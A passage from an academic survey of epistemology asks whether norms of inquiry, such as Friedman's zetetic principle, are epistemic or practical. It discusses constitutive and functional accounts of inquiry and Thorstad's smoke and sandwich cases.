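Cao divides the norms of belief into two sets. The first guides people as they inquire and helps them generate knowledge, and Cao agrees with Friedman that these norms need significant revision. The second consists of universal standards that people use to assess one another's beliefs and hold one another to account, and it governs how knowledge passes from person to person. Cao thinks the conflict with norms of inquiry appears only when we mistake these standards for advice to inquirers.

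Suppose a man running to the stop asks the counter whether his bus has gone. As an inquirer, she should not have looked, but her belief is as good as anyone's, and he has good reason to rely on it. This also explains why Domínguez's Marcus may tell the police where the pickpocket went, although he should have been doing his homework. The police need to know whether Marcus's belief meets the standard, and that does not depend on how he should have spent his afternoon.

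Cao's division removes the contradiction if the standards for assessing beliefs do not also permit the counter to form them. But then "permitted" means less than Friedman's critics wanted. It means that others have no epistemic complaint about the belief, which does not permit the counter to stop counting.

Florian Steinberger draws a similar distinction for logic in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*. He separates directives that a person follows in reasoning, standards for evaluating reasoning, and appraisals of other people. His division is finer than Cao's, which uses the same norms to evaluate beliefs and to hold believers to account. The difference might matter in the bus example, where the counter's belief meets the standard but her employer may still hold her to account for how she formed it.

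In a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Maximilian van Remmen argues that logic provides ideal standards for evaluating what someone believes at a given time, alongside norms such as evidentialism. Facts about what follows from what also guide people's deductions when they inquire, and he counts the norms of logic as zetetic in this role. If the counter believes that a bus is passing but denies that any vehicle is, her beliefs are inconsistent, however busy she is. But that does not mean she should spend the afternoon deducing that a bus or a camel is passing.

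Van Remmen uses the distinction to ask whether logic is autonomous, meaning that it provides norms beyond the more general epistemic ones. He thinks the arguments against autonomy succeed only for logic's evaluative role, and that there is a strong case for autonomy where logic guides deduction. This makes logic a useful check on proposals like Cao's. If the two roles differ in whether they depend on more general norms, they are probably not just two descriptions of the same norms.

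### What becomes of the permission to judge

Of the philosophers discussed here who keep separate norms on belief, only Flamini leaves intact the original permission to form a belief on excellent evidence. Haziza makes it conditional, Thorstad replaces it with a permission to have beliefs, and Cao allows universal norms on belief only as standards of assessment. Friedman was right that, if ZIP is epistemic, excellent evidence does not always permit a person to form a belief, and Haziza, Thorstad and Cao all concede this.

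Their disagreement with her about what should replace the permission affects only one half of the unity thesis, the claim that every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry. Friedman could accept Haziza's conditional norm and keep that claim, because if taking a stance is opening or closing a question, a norm about which stance to take can be a norm of inquiry. She would have more difficulty with a standard that the counter's belief still meets long after the bus has passed, when nobody is asking about it any more.

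## Inquiry compared with chess and hockey, and its norms with their rules

Friedman gives only a loose account of where the norms of her single domain come from. Other philosophers have tried to derive the norms of belief and inquiry from one source, and many start from a comparison with games.

The aim of chess is checkmate, which explains much of what a player should do. She should keep her king safe and give checkmate if she can do so on this move. These norms apply to her because she is playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces around only to see how they look is not playing, so she makes no mistake by missing a checkmate. Philosophers call such norms constitutive, meaning that being subject to them is part of what it is to engage in the activity.

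### Knowledge as the checkmate of inquiry

Kelp (2021) holds that someone who inquires into a question, such as when the ferry leaves, aims to settle it, while someone who inquires into a phenomenon, such as the tides, aims to understand it. Kelp (2014), in *Two for the Knowledge Goal of Inquiry*, argued that the goal of inquiry is knowledge. According to Fleisher, in *Epistemic Practices*, Kelp treats this aim as constitutive of inquiry and takes all epistemic norms to be constitutive norms of inquiry. On this view, the aim of knowledge explains both why a traveller who is inquiring into when the ferry leaves should read the timetable, which is a way of coming to know, and why he should not trust a hunch, which will not give him knowledge.

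The comparison does not settle what inquiry aims at. Beddor thinks the view that it aims at knowledge conflicts with the attractive idea that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them. He proposes that inquirers aim instead at degrees of confidence with as much epistemic value as possible. Buckareff, in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, prefers understanding as the aim. Friedman herself has objected that inquiry has no constitutive aim of the sort games have, because people did not invent inquiry as they invented games.

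The comparison also depends on which norms of chess we mean, since some determine which moves are legal and others which legal moves are good. If epistemic norms guide people to knowledge, they correspond to norms of good play. González de Prado, in *The Rules and Aims of Inquiry*, instead treats norms of belief as the rules, which determine which beliefs are correct, and derives norms of inquiry from the inquirer's aims. In his example, Elsa should be finishing an urgent investigation but counts the tiles in the room instead. Her belief about the tiles is like sacrificing a queen for nothing, which is legal but foolish, and chess is not incoherent for allowing it.

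Each version has some support. Following the evidence is an obvious way to reach the truth, while the way a knight moves has no obvious connection with checkmate, so norms on belief look more like advice on playing well than like rules about which moves are legal. But a chess player who ignores good advice and wins has still won, whereas someone who guesses correctly has believed badly. Kelp can answer that the lucky guesser has not won, because a lucky guess is not knowledge. He could not say this if the aim were only true belief.

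### Leaving the game

The obvious objection to the comparison is that one can decline to play chess or quit in the middle of a game. Epistemic norms seem harder to avoid. Kelly's cinema-goer never wanted to know how the film ends, but she still must not disbelieve a reliable spoiler.

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, replies that there are two ways to escape a norm. A norm is jurisdictionally escapable if people can put themselves where it no longer applies to them. For example, a chess player who should move her queen, but takes a phone call and never returns to the game, has not broken any norm of chess. A norm is normatively escapable if it applies to people but they have no reason to care. A guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, but may have no reason to care.

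Hanson argues that epistemic norms are jurisdictionally escapable. She borrows a case from Adam Leite, in which someone at a convention centre idly notices that everybody coming out of a certain door has a dog. He has good evidence that the next person will have one too. He does nothing wrong by not forming that belief if he is thinking about something else, but it would be wrong not to form it if he were curious about the next person. Hanson therefore rejects Nelson's view that there are no epistemic requirements to believe.

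Epistemic prohibitions are different, because nobody can faultlessly believe a contradiction. Chess has the same asymmetry. A player can avoid a requirement to move her queen by leaving the game, but she cannot violate a ban on moving her knight without making a move in the game. Hanson concludes that epistemic norms are constitutive norms of the activity of considering whether something is so.

This answers much of the objection. The cinema-goer may put the ending out of her mind, but if she considers whether the hero dies, the norms apply to her, whether or not she wanted to know. Hanson also thinks that epistemic norms matter in their own right, and so are not normatively escapable, but she argues only that this is possible. David Enoch pointed out that someone who finds himself playing chess, with no reason to care about the game, has no reason to try for checkmate. Hanson replies that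 what is true of chess need not be true of every activity with constitutive norms.

The account works less well for beliefs that nobody is thinking about. Suppose a traveller convinced himself last year, by wishful thinking, that he never gets seasick, and has not thought about it since. On this account, the norm against wishful thinking should not apply to him now, yet his belief still seems faulty. Hanson says that anyone who forms a forbidden belief must be considering the matter. That is plausible, but a person can have a belief without considering the matter. She mentions maintaining beliefs as another activity that might have constitutive norms. But if having a belief is enough to count as maintaining it, people are engaged in that activity even when they are asleep.

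The account also cannot cover every norm of inquiry. Hanson compares a thinker with someone who plays several opponents at once and can leave one game without leaving the others. If such a player lingers over a lovely position on one board while her clock runs down on another, her move on the first board may be excellent even though the delay loses her the second game. The person who looks up from counting windows to watch the crowd is in the same situation. There is no contradiction, because the norms of one game do not govern which board she should attend to. But many norms of inquiry do govern such choices, including which questions to open, which to answer first and when to give up, and these cannot all be constitutive norms of considering a single question.

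### Knowledge as the function of inquiry

Opting out is also harder if the aim belongs to the practice rather than to the people who take part in it. Mona Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction*, argues that the epistemic function of our cognitive systems is to generate knowledge, and that epistemic norms follow from this function. She attributes the same function to the practice of inquiry.

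She understands functions as biologists often do. The function of hearts is to pump blood because they did so in the past, this benefited the animals that had them, and that benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. Inquiry has likewise produced knowledge, which is epistemically valuable, and this helps explain why people still inquire. Norms describe how something works when it reliably fulfils its function in normal conditions. A resting heart ought to beat at a certain rate, whatever its owner wants. Similarly, someone who ignores compelling evidence is malfunctioning, even if the subject bores them.

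Something can also work properly without fulfilling its function. In an example from Peter Graham, a surgeon connects a healthy heart to a circuit of orange juice. The heart pumps no blood, but nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, someone deceived by a skilful forger may believe just as she should and still not know.

Simion's account explains better than Kelp's why indifference is no excuse. It also makes every epistemic norm a norm of inquiry, but largely because Simion, like Kelp, uses "inquiry" broadly enough to cover automatic perceptual beliefs. She also counts assertions and suspensions of judgment as moves in the practice. Someone who uses "inquiry" only for the pursuit of an answer can accept everything she says about functions and still deny that every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry, which is half of the unity thesis.

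The function of inquiry does not clearly support ZIP either. If that function is to generate knowledge, someone who spends the hour watching the crowd seems to fulfil it better than someone who counts windows, at least if we judge by the number of things each learns. Simion could reply that inquiry has survived because it produced knowledge people needed. But then practical needs help determine the function, and she wants the epistemic domain to be independent, with knowledge as its central value.

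### Reasons that come from questions

On Steglich-Petersen's theory, a reason to answer a question is also a reason to take any step that helps answer it. The theory does not need a constitutive aim or a function. He counts believing the right answer as a means to succeeding in an inquiry, in the way that jogging is a means to getting exercise. The belief does not cause the success, since someone who believes the right answer has already reached the aim, just as someone who jogs is already exercising.

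The example of Tom, who hears a strange noise behind him, shows how this is meant to work. Before he turns round, he has little reason to believe that a cat made the noise, because many other things could have made it. He has a much stronger reason to turn round, since he will probably then see what made it. Once he sees the cat, he has a strong reason to believe that it made the noise. Kelly thinks the example involves two kinds of reason, but Steglich-Petersen needs only one to explain it.

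He gives no formula for the strength of these reasons, but simple multiplication shows the idea. Let R be the strength of the reason to find out whether p, and Pr(p) the probability of p on one's evidence:

- Reason to believe p = R × Pr(p)
- Reason to believe not-p = R × Pr(not-p)

As long as R is above zero, there is more reason to believe the more probable answer, however important the question is. So evidence determines what to believe about a given question, much as traditional epistemologists say. R matters when questions compete, which is why the reason to keep counting windows outweighs any reason to form beliefs about passers-by.

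If R is zero, however, evidence provides no reason to believe either answer. Critics say that this is true of people like the cinema-goer, so the theory provides too few reasons for belief. Steglich-Petersen replies that what matters is whether someone has reason to seek the truth, not whether she wants to. He also asks how evidence could provide a reason to hold a belief, by making it likely to be true, if there were no reason to have a true belief on the question.

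A traditional epistemologist can answer with Domínguez's distinction between correctness and authority. The cinema-goer's evidence shows which belief would be correct, even if she has no reason to want a correct belief about the film. One could also suppose that everybody has some reason to seek the truth about everything. Steglich-Petersen does not believe this, but he notes that his account is compatible with it and, if it were true, would yield the same epistemic reasons as strict evidentialism.

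Steglich-Petersen's view differs from Friedman's identity claim because he treats epistemic reasons as only a subclass of the reasons for inquiring. Tom's reason to turn round, for example, is a reason for inquiring but not an epistemic one. The principle behind both kinds of reason also applies outside inquiry, since it explains why someone who has reason to avoid cancer has reason to stop smoking. Steglich-Petersen thus unifies belief and inquiry by treating both as cases of taking means to worthwhile ends.

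### The rules of a social practice

Fleisher looks for the common source in social practices, which are patterns of activity in which people respond to what others do. An epistemic practice is one that aims at truth, knowledge or understanding and has rules that promote them reliably enough. Epistemic norms are the internal rules of such practices. He wants to explain four facts about them:

- Following epistemic norms is useful for gaining truth and knowledge.
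- The norms seem to apply even to people who do not care about gaining either.
- Not everything that promotes knowledge is epistemically permissible. Viola, an atheist scientist, could get a grant and learn a great deal if she came to believe in God, but this does not make the belief rational.
- Different fields may have different norms. An ethnographic study can be excellent evidence in anthropology, but it would not meet the standards of high-energy physics.

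If epistemic norms exist because they are useful, it is puzzling that they apply to people who have no use for them and rule out a bargain as good as Viola's. Fleisher takes his solution from John Rawls's account of promising. The practice of promising is worth having because it does good. But someone who has promised to repay a debt is not allowed to give the money to charity just because that would do more good, since promises would be worthless if people reasoned like that. Similarly, usefulness justifies having an epistemic practice, but the rules of the practice determine what counts as a good reason for belief within it. The rules differ between fields because several sets would work well enough, and each community has to agree on one, as drivers have to agree on a side of the road.

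The rules of a practice apply even to people who do not care about it. Someone who joins a bowling league only to please a friend can still bowl badly. But Fleisher admits that people may sometimes reasonably ignore epistemic norms. His view is almost the reverse of Hanson's. She thinks people can avoid being subject to epistemic norms but cannot dismiss the ones that apply. He thinks a society's general epistemic practice covers nearly everyone in it, but its norms, rather like the rule about flip-flops, do not always matter to them.

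He uses hockey to show how one practice can have different rules for different activities. All hockey players pass and shoot, but making saves is the goaltender's speciality. Goaltending is also itself a practice within hockey, as oncology is within medicine. A goaltender may smother the puck in front of the net, whereas a teammate who does this gives away a penalty shot, and nobody finds the difference inconsistent. Similarly, an epistemic practice could have some rules for gathering evidence and others for forming beliefs.

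This does not yet remove the conflict Friedman found, because the person counting windows is a single player whose act seems both permitted and forbidden. Fleisher therefore divides the act in two, following Ernest Sosa's discussion of basketball. A player who should have passed can still take a perfect shot. Similarly, the person counting windows should not have chosen to form a belief about the colour of a passing cab, but given that she did, she was permitted to believe it was yellow.

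Fleisher acknowledges that Thorstad and Haziza had made similar proposals. He adds that we should expect the division because practices often have separate rules for separate performances. Like Haziza, he gives up the claim that excellent evidence always permits forming a belief. He also says that, all epistemic things considered, she should not have formed any belief about the cab. Thorstad's later view does not allow such a verdict, because it includes no epistemic norms of inquiry.

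Falbo and others object that if practices generate norms, there will be far too many kinds of norm, including norms of making mince pies. Fleisher accepts them all and says we care more about epistemic norms because knowledge matters more than pies. He also says people can evaluate a practice from within, by looking for incoherence, or from another practice, such as the general epistemic practice of their society.

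He takes most seriously the objection that racist or sexist practices might count as epistemic, in which case their rules would justify prejudiced beliefs. He replies that such practices are not reliable enough, at least when their members are in a position to know of better rules. He adds that people can accept good rules they regularly break, and that prejudiced rules conflict with the core rules about following evidence, which make a practice epistemic.

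These replies work best for rules about what to believe. But suppose medical researchers have a convention of studying heart disease only in men. Their conclusions about men may all fit the evidence perfectly. Fleisher can say that studying women too would obviously yield more knowledge. But if the researchers can afford only one study, and a study of women would be just as informative, it is not clear that their convention fails his test.

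The differences between fields also make Fleisher's single domain less coherent than Friedman's is supposed to be. A doctor who also works as an anthropologist may have ethnographic evidence good enough for belief by one field's standards but not the other's. Fleisher suspects that each society has one overarching epistemic practice, which might settle such cases, but his theory does not require one.

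### Full unity and partial unity

Of these theories, Kelp's comes closest to full unity, since he takes all epistemic norms to be norms of inquiry and derives them from its aim. The converse, that all norms of inquiry are epistemic, follows if every norm that guides inquirers towards that aim is epistemic, which some of Friedman's critics deny. Simion also takes all epistemic norms to be norms of inquiry, in her broad sense, but she counts a norm of inquiry as epistemic only if the norm comes from the function of generating knowledge. If inquiry also has practical functions, it will have practical norms too.

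Steglich-Petersen supports only the claim that the epistemic falls within the zetetic. Fleisher supports the converse, since he explicitly says that norms of inquiry are epistemic norms, but his epistemic practices also have rules for belief that apply to people who are not pursuing any question. Hanson connects norms on belief with considering a question, which can take only a second and need not involve looking for anything. She does not discuss whether norms on gathering evidence are epistemic. González de Prado unifies the two sorts of norm the least. He places both in one practice but says that "permissible" means "correct" when we apply the rules and "advisable" when we consider the aims.

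## Smoke outside the window, and whether norms of inquiry are practical

Someone is reading a stimulating philosophy book when she notices smoke outside her window. She can go on reading, or stop and find out where the smoke is coming from. Obviously she ought to find out. Thorstad, who devised the case, points out that it makes no difference which inquiry would teach her more. Even if the smoke comes from a neighbour's barbecue and the next chapter would have given her a new understanding of free will, she ought to get up and look.

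Reading the book and looking into the smoke are both inquiries, so a norm requiring her to look into the smoke is a norm of inquiry. If that norm serves to protect her house rather than to increase her knowledge, then not every norm of inquiry is epistemic, and the unity thesis is false. Thorstad goes further and argues that no norms of inquiry are epistemic, a view he calls epistemic nihilism for inquiry. On this view, nobody has an epistemic duty to open or close an inquiry, to gather evidence, or to avoid trivial questions.

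He asks why philosophers came to think that belief has a special kind of norm, finds three main reasons, and argues that none of them applies to inquiry. He does not start from a definition of "epistemic" because philosophers use the word in too many ways, and some definitions would make his view true or false automatically.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to look

One reason to give belief norms of its own is that only evidence seems to count as a reason for belief. Kelly argues that a reason for a belief must be something on which a person could base it. Someone may look for evidence that God exists, or try to have faith, because she wants to go to heaven. But she cannot believe that God exists on that basis.

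Inquiry responds to much else. The reader can look out of the window because she is afraid for her house.

Nishi Shah reaches Kelly's conclusion by considering how people make up their minds. He relies on two premises:

- Deliberative constraint: something is a reason to do a thing only if it can move a person by serving as a premise when she deliberates about whether to do it.
- Transparency: the question whether to believe p inevitably gives way to the question whether p is true.

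If the reader asks whether to believe that the shed is on fire, she will soon be asking whether it is on fire, and only evidence about the shed helps answer that. The fact that the belief would frighten her is irrelevant. But when she asks whether to go and look, she also has to consider how much the answer matters, how long it would take to find out, and what else she could be doing.

Thorstad finds further support in a strategy he credits to Jonathan Way, which reinterprets apparent practical reasons for belief as reasons to do something. On this strategy, the importance of a comfortable retirement is a reason to get oneself to have accurate beliefs about retirement, rather than a reason to have them. People usually get such beliefs by reading, taking classes or consulting a financial planner, so the practical reasons that do not apply to belief are reasons for inquiry.

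This shows that there are practical reasons to inquire, which hardly anybody denies, but it does not show that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry. People can have prudential reasons to keep a promise even though there are also moral norms about keeping promises. Thorstad needs only the weaker conclusion that this argument for special norms on belief does not support special norms on inquiry.

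Some philosophers, including Susanna Rinard, also reject Kelly's claim about belief. Rejecting it only weakens the case for special norms on belief, so it does not help those who think norms of inquiry are epistemic. But if there were no special norms on belief, the traditional view would be false too.

### What people say one ought to do

Another reason to posit epistemic norms comes from ordinary language. In the 1950s, Chisholm tried to explain claims about what people ought to believe in terms of the "ought" of ethics. Roderick Firth replied that a separate, epistemic notion of rationality would explain them better. Suppose a man has plenty of evidence that he is a bad dancer but would enjoy himself more if he thought he was a good one. People say he ought to believe he is a bad dancer, and if he believes the opposite, they call his belief irrational, however much he enjoys it.

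According to Thorstad, talk about inquiry follows the opposite pattern. People readily say that the reader ought to investigate the smoke and that it would be irrational to go on reading. They do not change their minds when told that the book would have taught her more, unless that alters what she has most reason to do overall. He concludes, as he does about the detective who goes home to her family, that people are weighing all the inquirer's reasons together. He cites no survey, but few people would disagree with him about the smoke.

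However, Flores and Woodard point out that other demands often override the demand to respond to one's evidence, too. Suppose the reader has just read enough to work out what is wrong with the author's argument. If there is smoke outside, the danger means she ought not to work it out now. So practical reasons affect when she should form a belief about the argument, but not which belief the evidence supports. The contrast may therefore be between choosing an answer and choosing how to spend one's time, rather than between belief and inquiry. This contrast is no problem for Thorstad, who applies the evidence norm to beliefs and not to the process of reaching them.

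A more serious worry is that people tend to give an overall verdict whenever someone asks what to do. If we asked whether the guest with the oysters ought to eat one, most people would say no, but that would not show that etiquette has no rule about it. People express the rule in other remarks, such as that it was rude of him to refuse. So we should ask whether they make similar remarks about inquiry.

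Flores and Woodard think some assessments of inquiry are neither moral nor all-things-considered. Their example is the excellent gossip, who is open to moral criticism for prying into other people's lives but gathers evidence about them so well that others trust her on the subject. A discreet person deserves moral praise but is a worse source. Praise for the gossip does seem to be such an assessment, but it is praise for a skill, and it does not follow that she ought in any sense to have pried. Thorstad limits his thesis to what is rational or justified and what people ought to do, and says he is not discussing virtue or bias.

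Peláez's example is closer to what his critics need. Someone wastes an afternoon looking into a conspiracy theory, ignoring counterevidence and relying on poor sources. She should not have been looking into it, but we can still say that she ought to have used better sources. This "ought" is not an overall verdict, so people do not always weigh all of an inquirer's reasons together. Yet we can also say that a burglar ought to have worn gloves, and nobody thinks burglary norms form a special domain. The example shows that there are narrower "oughts" about inquiry, but it does not show that they are epistemic.

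### Knowledge and film spoilers

Philosophers have also posited special norms on belief because their theories need them. Many epistemologists have tried to analyse knowledge as justified true belief plus some further condition, and this analysis needs a specifically epistemic kind of justification. Suppose someone managed to believe in God purely in order to get into heaven, and God does exist. The belief would be true and very useful, but its usefulness would not bring it any closer to being knowledge.

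Thorstad replies that this gives us no reason to posit epistemic norms on inquiry, because beliefs, not inquiries, amount to knowledge. How someone inquires may affect whether her belief is justified, but as the shipowner's case showed, that is not enough to create a duty to inquire. Friedman would say that norms of inquiry are connected to knowledge because following them leads to it. But this connection is looser, and eating lunch may lead to knowledge too.

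Epistemic norms on belief are also supposed to reflect how people properly settle what to believe, which is by considering the evidence. The corresponding claim about inquiry is that people settle whether to inquire by considering how much they would learn. Kelly's cinema-goer is a counterexample, since she knows she would learn something and still refuses. Thorstad connects this with the Humean theory of motivation, on which nobody acts without a desire or something like one. If that is right, the prospect of knowledge will not move someone who has no interest in it.

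The cinema-goer's refusal proves little by itself. Moral considerations may also fail to move someone who does not care about morality, but we do not conclude from this that there are no moral norms. Thorstad also admits that his use of Hume fits badly with transparency, since it is unclear why people would need a desire to settle what to do but not what to believe.

The smoke case is better evidence because it is about what should settle the question. The reader should decide by considering the danger to her house, not how much she would learn. But no norm from a single domain can settle what to do if norms from other domains can outweigh it. By this standard, moral norms of inquiry, such as the norm against looking into a friend's diary, would not exist either. So the argument cannot show that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry. At most, it shows that we do not need them to explain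 how people should decide what to investigate. Thorstad invites his opponents to name something else that such norms would explain.

### Inquiry as part of life

Thorstad's nihilism is milder than it sounds, because he accepts that ZIP may be true and important and denies only that it is epistemic. He also thinks epistemologists should study inquiry, and he shares Friedman's worry about theories that consider only the present moment.

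He even accepts that there are epistemic reasons to inquire, since the fact that an inquiry would lead to knowledge counts in its favour. But he thinks little follows from calling such reasons epistemic. If an inquiry would benefit his dog Leo, he could call that a "Leonic" reason, but there would be no Leonic kind of rationality. Sometimes a person's epistemic reasons are decisive and she ought to follow them, and at other times she ought to do what her boss tells her, but we do not need a special sense of "ought" for either case.

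Thorstad proposes all-things-considered norms in place of epistemic ones, and these apply to inquiry as they do to any other activity. Borrowing from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who described thinking about what to do as thinking about how to live, he writes that "thinking how to inquire is thinking how to live". A detective, for example, has to decide whether to take a murder case, how many witnesses to interview and whether to check her conclusion before accusing anyone. She may also have to decide whether to interview the victim's fiancée or dismiss her as hysterical. The fiancée probably knows something useful, and it also matters that people often dismiss women's testimony out of prejudice. On this view, everything that might result from the detective's choices is relevant to how she should inquire.

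If we have no good way of dividing norms of inquiry into epistemic and non-epistemic ones, the unity thesis, on which they are all epistemic, seems to fit just as well as Thorstad's view that none are. Thorstad admits that the two views have much in common, but objects that Friedman's would make "epistemic" apply to norms that depend on considerations of every kind. This is a serious objection, because if the norm that requires the reader to go to the window is epistemic, then the risk of losing one's house is relevant to what one epistemically ought to do.

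According to Thorstad's book, an inquiry is right only if it is the best one available. In Syndicate's symposium on the book, Z Quanbeck objects that this single overall standard is too demanding, because hardly anybody would then inquire rationally. People who read celebrity gossip, for example, could be finding out how to do the most good instead. If there are also epistemic norms, someone who reads gossip carefully can be rational in one important sense and irrational in another.

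Thorstad answers that extra norms would bring extra demands. The philosopher Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, and epistemic rationality might require everyone to do the same, which Thorstad does not want. But he assumes that epistemic norms would require people to learn as much as possible, and the imperfect duties that Flores and Woodard suggest would not. A norm also does not force anyone to make a sacrifice when other reasons outweigh it.

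### Cooking, gardening and the word "practical"

Falbo also denies that norms of inquiry are distinctively epistemic, but her argument does not depend on why philosophers posited epistemic norms for belief. Charlie wants to cook a gourmet dinner, so he has a reason to go to the grocery shop. Lee wants a lush vegetable garden, so she has a reason to water her plants. We could call these reasons gastronomic and horticultural, but it would be odd to conclude that there are separate domains of gastronomic and horticultural norms. It is simpler to say that practical norms govern the pursuit of all goals. Darius, who should be counting windows, has a goal that involves knowledge, but that does not make the norms on his counting epistemic, just as Lee's goal does not make the norms on her watering horticultural.

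Kelp's theory suggests the reply that inquiry might have its own domain because its aim is essential to it. Nobody can inquire without trying to find something out, whereas people can go grocery shopping without planning to cook, perhaps because they need detergent. Falbo answers that archery, snooker and Pokémon also have essential aims, so each of them would then need its own domain.

But she moves too quickly from the claim that a goal's subject matter does not determine the domain to the claim that the norms are practical. If someone has a moral duty to visit a sick friend and can get there only by bus, her duty to catch the bus is moral too. So a domain can include norms on taking the means to an end if the requirement to pursue that end belongs to the domain. Nobody has a horticultural duty to grow vegetables, which explains why Lee has no horticultural duty to water them.

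We can therefore classify ZIP better by asking why the inquirer should want an answer. Most of Friedman's examples then favour Falbo, because the inquirers need answers for practical purposes, such as running a business or fixing a fuse box. But Friedman also mentions inquiries that people pursue only out of deep curiosity, for example about the difference between a domain and a kingdom of life. The reason for pursuing these is less clearly practical, although Falbo can say that curiosity is a desire like any other.

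Falbo also thinks it is useful to evaluate belief and inquiry separately, and borrows two characters from Kelly to show why. One always believes exactly what her evidence supports but never does the thinking she would need to do to reach her goals. The other does all the thinking he needs to do but fails to reach his goals because his beliefs are pathologically irrational. They clearly have different faults, but Friedman could say that both are bad inquirers, just as two tennis players can both be bad, one because of his serve and the other because of his backhand. The example therefore supports two kinds of evaluation but not necessarily two domains.

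Friedman replies by asking what it means to call ZIP practical. A norm can be both practical and epistemic if "practical" means that it tells people what to do rather than what state to be in. The same is true if "practical" means that it concerns taking means to ends. Some philosophers think people should follow their evidence only because they are trying to know more. They treat every epistemic norm as instrumental but still regard these norms as epistemic. Friedman doubts that anyone has identified another sense of "practical" in which a practical norm can't be epistemic.

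On one account, a norm is practical if a consideration such as a bribe can affect what it requires. Thorstad's all-things-considered norms meet this condition, though in the Syndicate symposium he avoids calling them practical because they also take the value of knowledge into account. ZIP is harder to classify. Offering the person counting money to stop doesn't change what ZIP requires, as long as she still wants to know the number. But money may be the only reason she wants to know it. Friedman is therefore right that an instrumental norm need not be practical in a way that prevents it from being epistemic. This removes an objection to counting ZIP as epistemic, but it is not a reason to do so.

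The smoke case also bears on Friedman's worry that a practical ZIP would give practical norms a lot of influence over belief. If the reader has a practical obligation to get up, she is not practically permitted to stay and form beliefs about the next chapter. But Kelly and Shah can accept this influence, because it affects which questions she considers and when. Once she considers a question, only the evidence is relevant to which answer she should believe.

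### An outweighed norm or no norm

Friedman could treat the smoke like the welding accident, where the person counting may have better reason to leave even though she zetetically ought to keep counting. On this view, the reader epistemically ought to keep reading, but the danger outweighs this. If so, the smoke case does not rule out an epistemic norm of inquiry.

The two cases differ, though, because the person counting would leave an inquiry to deal with an accident, whereas the reader leaves one inquiry for another. She wants to know both what the next chapter says and where the smoke is coming from. Friedman sets such competing questions aside when she states ZIP, so she needs a further norm that ranks them.

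That norm might rank questions by how much the reader would learn from answering them. Then, if the book is more instructive, she epistemically ought to keep reading, but the danger outweighs this epistemic requirement. It might instead rank questions by how much she needs the answers, in which case the norms of inquiry themselves require her to look into the smoke. Friedman would probably prefer this ranking, since she thinks epistemology should help people get the information they want and need. But then her epistemic norm depends on the danger of fire, as her critics would expect of a practical norm.

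We might try to detect an outweighed epistemic norm by removing whatever outweighs it. Suppose there is no smoke and the reader has a free evening. She can choose between two books. She would enjoy them equally and neither has any practical use, but one would teach her far more. It seems she ought to read that one. Friedman's side can explain this with an epistemic norm that nothing now outweighs. But Thorstad can explain it equally well, because he accepts that the prospect of knowledge is a reason to inquire, and here it is the only reason to choose one book over the other.

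To tell the two views apart, we need a case in which someone inquires as she has most reason to overall but still seems to do something epistemically wrong. Nothing seems wrong with the reader's decision to get up, even if the book would have taught her more. Levi, who looks only for evidence that his teammates like him, is a better candidate. Suppose this makes him happier and harms nobody. If all his reasons count together, he may be inquiring as he ought to, yet his search still seems biased. Thorstad could answer that a search can be biased without violating any norm about what one ought to do. But if he is wrong, there are epistemic norms for how to look for an answer, even if the choice of which question to pursue is entirely practical.

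## Stopping for a sandwich, and what makes a norm epistemic

Singer and Aronowitz, in *What Epistemic Reasons Are For*, describe Alice, who has spent four hours trying to imagine how to turn a sphere inside out without cutting, tearing or creasing it. She is close to succeeding, but hunger has made her foggy-headed, and she knows that a sandwich would help her go on. It seems obvious that she should eat one, but less obvious whether this "should" is epistemic.

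Nomy Arpaly popularised the question in a 2017 blog post, "Epistemology and Sandwiches", and credited it to Sophie Horowitz. It matters to the unity thesis because Friedman counts norms of inquiry as epistemic on the grounds that they guide people towards knowledge, and eating lunch can also help people towards knowledge.

### Three claims about norms of inquiry

Thorstad finds three claims in Friedman's argument that norms of inquiry are epistemic:

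- Govern Inquiry: norms of inquiry govern the process of inquiry.
- Rational Pursuit: a rational person in pursuit of knowledge or understanding will follow them.
- Promotion: following them promotes knowledge or understanding.

He thinks Govern Inquiry will persuade only people who already believe that norms of inquiry are epistemic. Promotion is more informative, but it is equally true of the following norm:

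- Sandwich norm: anyone who has been inquiring for many hours ought to pause and eat a sandwich.

Many epistemologists deny that this norm is epistemic, although eating helps a tired inquirer learn more. If they are right, a norm can promote knowledge without being epistemic, so Promotion does not show that ZIP is epistemic.

Thorstad thinks Friedman bases Rational Pursuit on Promotion, so without Promotion it loses its support. On his reading, rational people who want knowledge follow norms of inquiry because that is how they get it. One could instead defend Rational Pursuit directly, since a rational person who wants to know something will obviously do what it takes to find out. But a rational person with a long proof to finish will also stop for lunch, so Rational Pursuit is true of the sandwich norm as well. It therefore cannot explain why ZIP would be epistemic if the sandwich norm is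 not.

Friedman would do better to accept the sandwich norm, at least when eating is necessary. She says that conforming to ZIP affects whether people gain knowledge "not merely in some superficial sense", and perhaps the sandwich helps only superficially, since raising Alice's blood sugar would help her just as much in a tennis match. But ZIP requires people to take all the necessary means to an answer, superficial or not. If the person counting windows is about to faint and will lose count unless she eats, ZIP requires her to eat. That duty would be epistemic if ZIP is, just as the duty to catch the bus to a sick friend is moral.

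One could also exclude the sandwich by saying that eating is not an act of inquiry. Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, attributes this reply to Fleisher and Palmira, but she doubts that acts of inquiry form a distinct class. Gathering evidence is the standard example of such an act, and everything people do gives them some evidence. When she ate tacos, for instance, she gained evidence that the salsa had not gone bad. This argument is inadequate, because someone who eats tacos for dinner is usually not trying to find out about the salsa. But picking out acts of inquiry by their aim does not clearly exclude Alice's sandwich, since she eats it to answer her question.

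### From evidence to lunch

Singer and Aronowitz think Alice does have an epistemic reason to eat. They argue for this in small steps, starting from the evidentialist idea that people have epistemic reasons to believe what their evidence supports. They could have derived their conclusion from the view that whatever leads to more true beliefs is epistemically good, but traditional epistemologists would reject that view.

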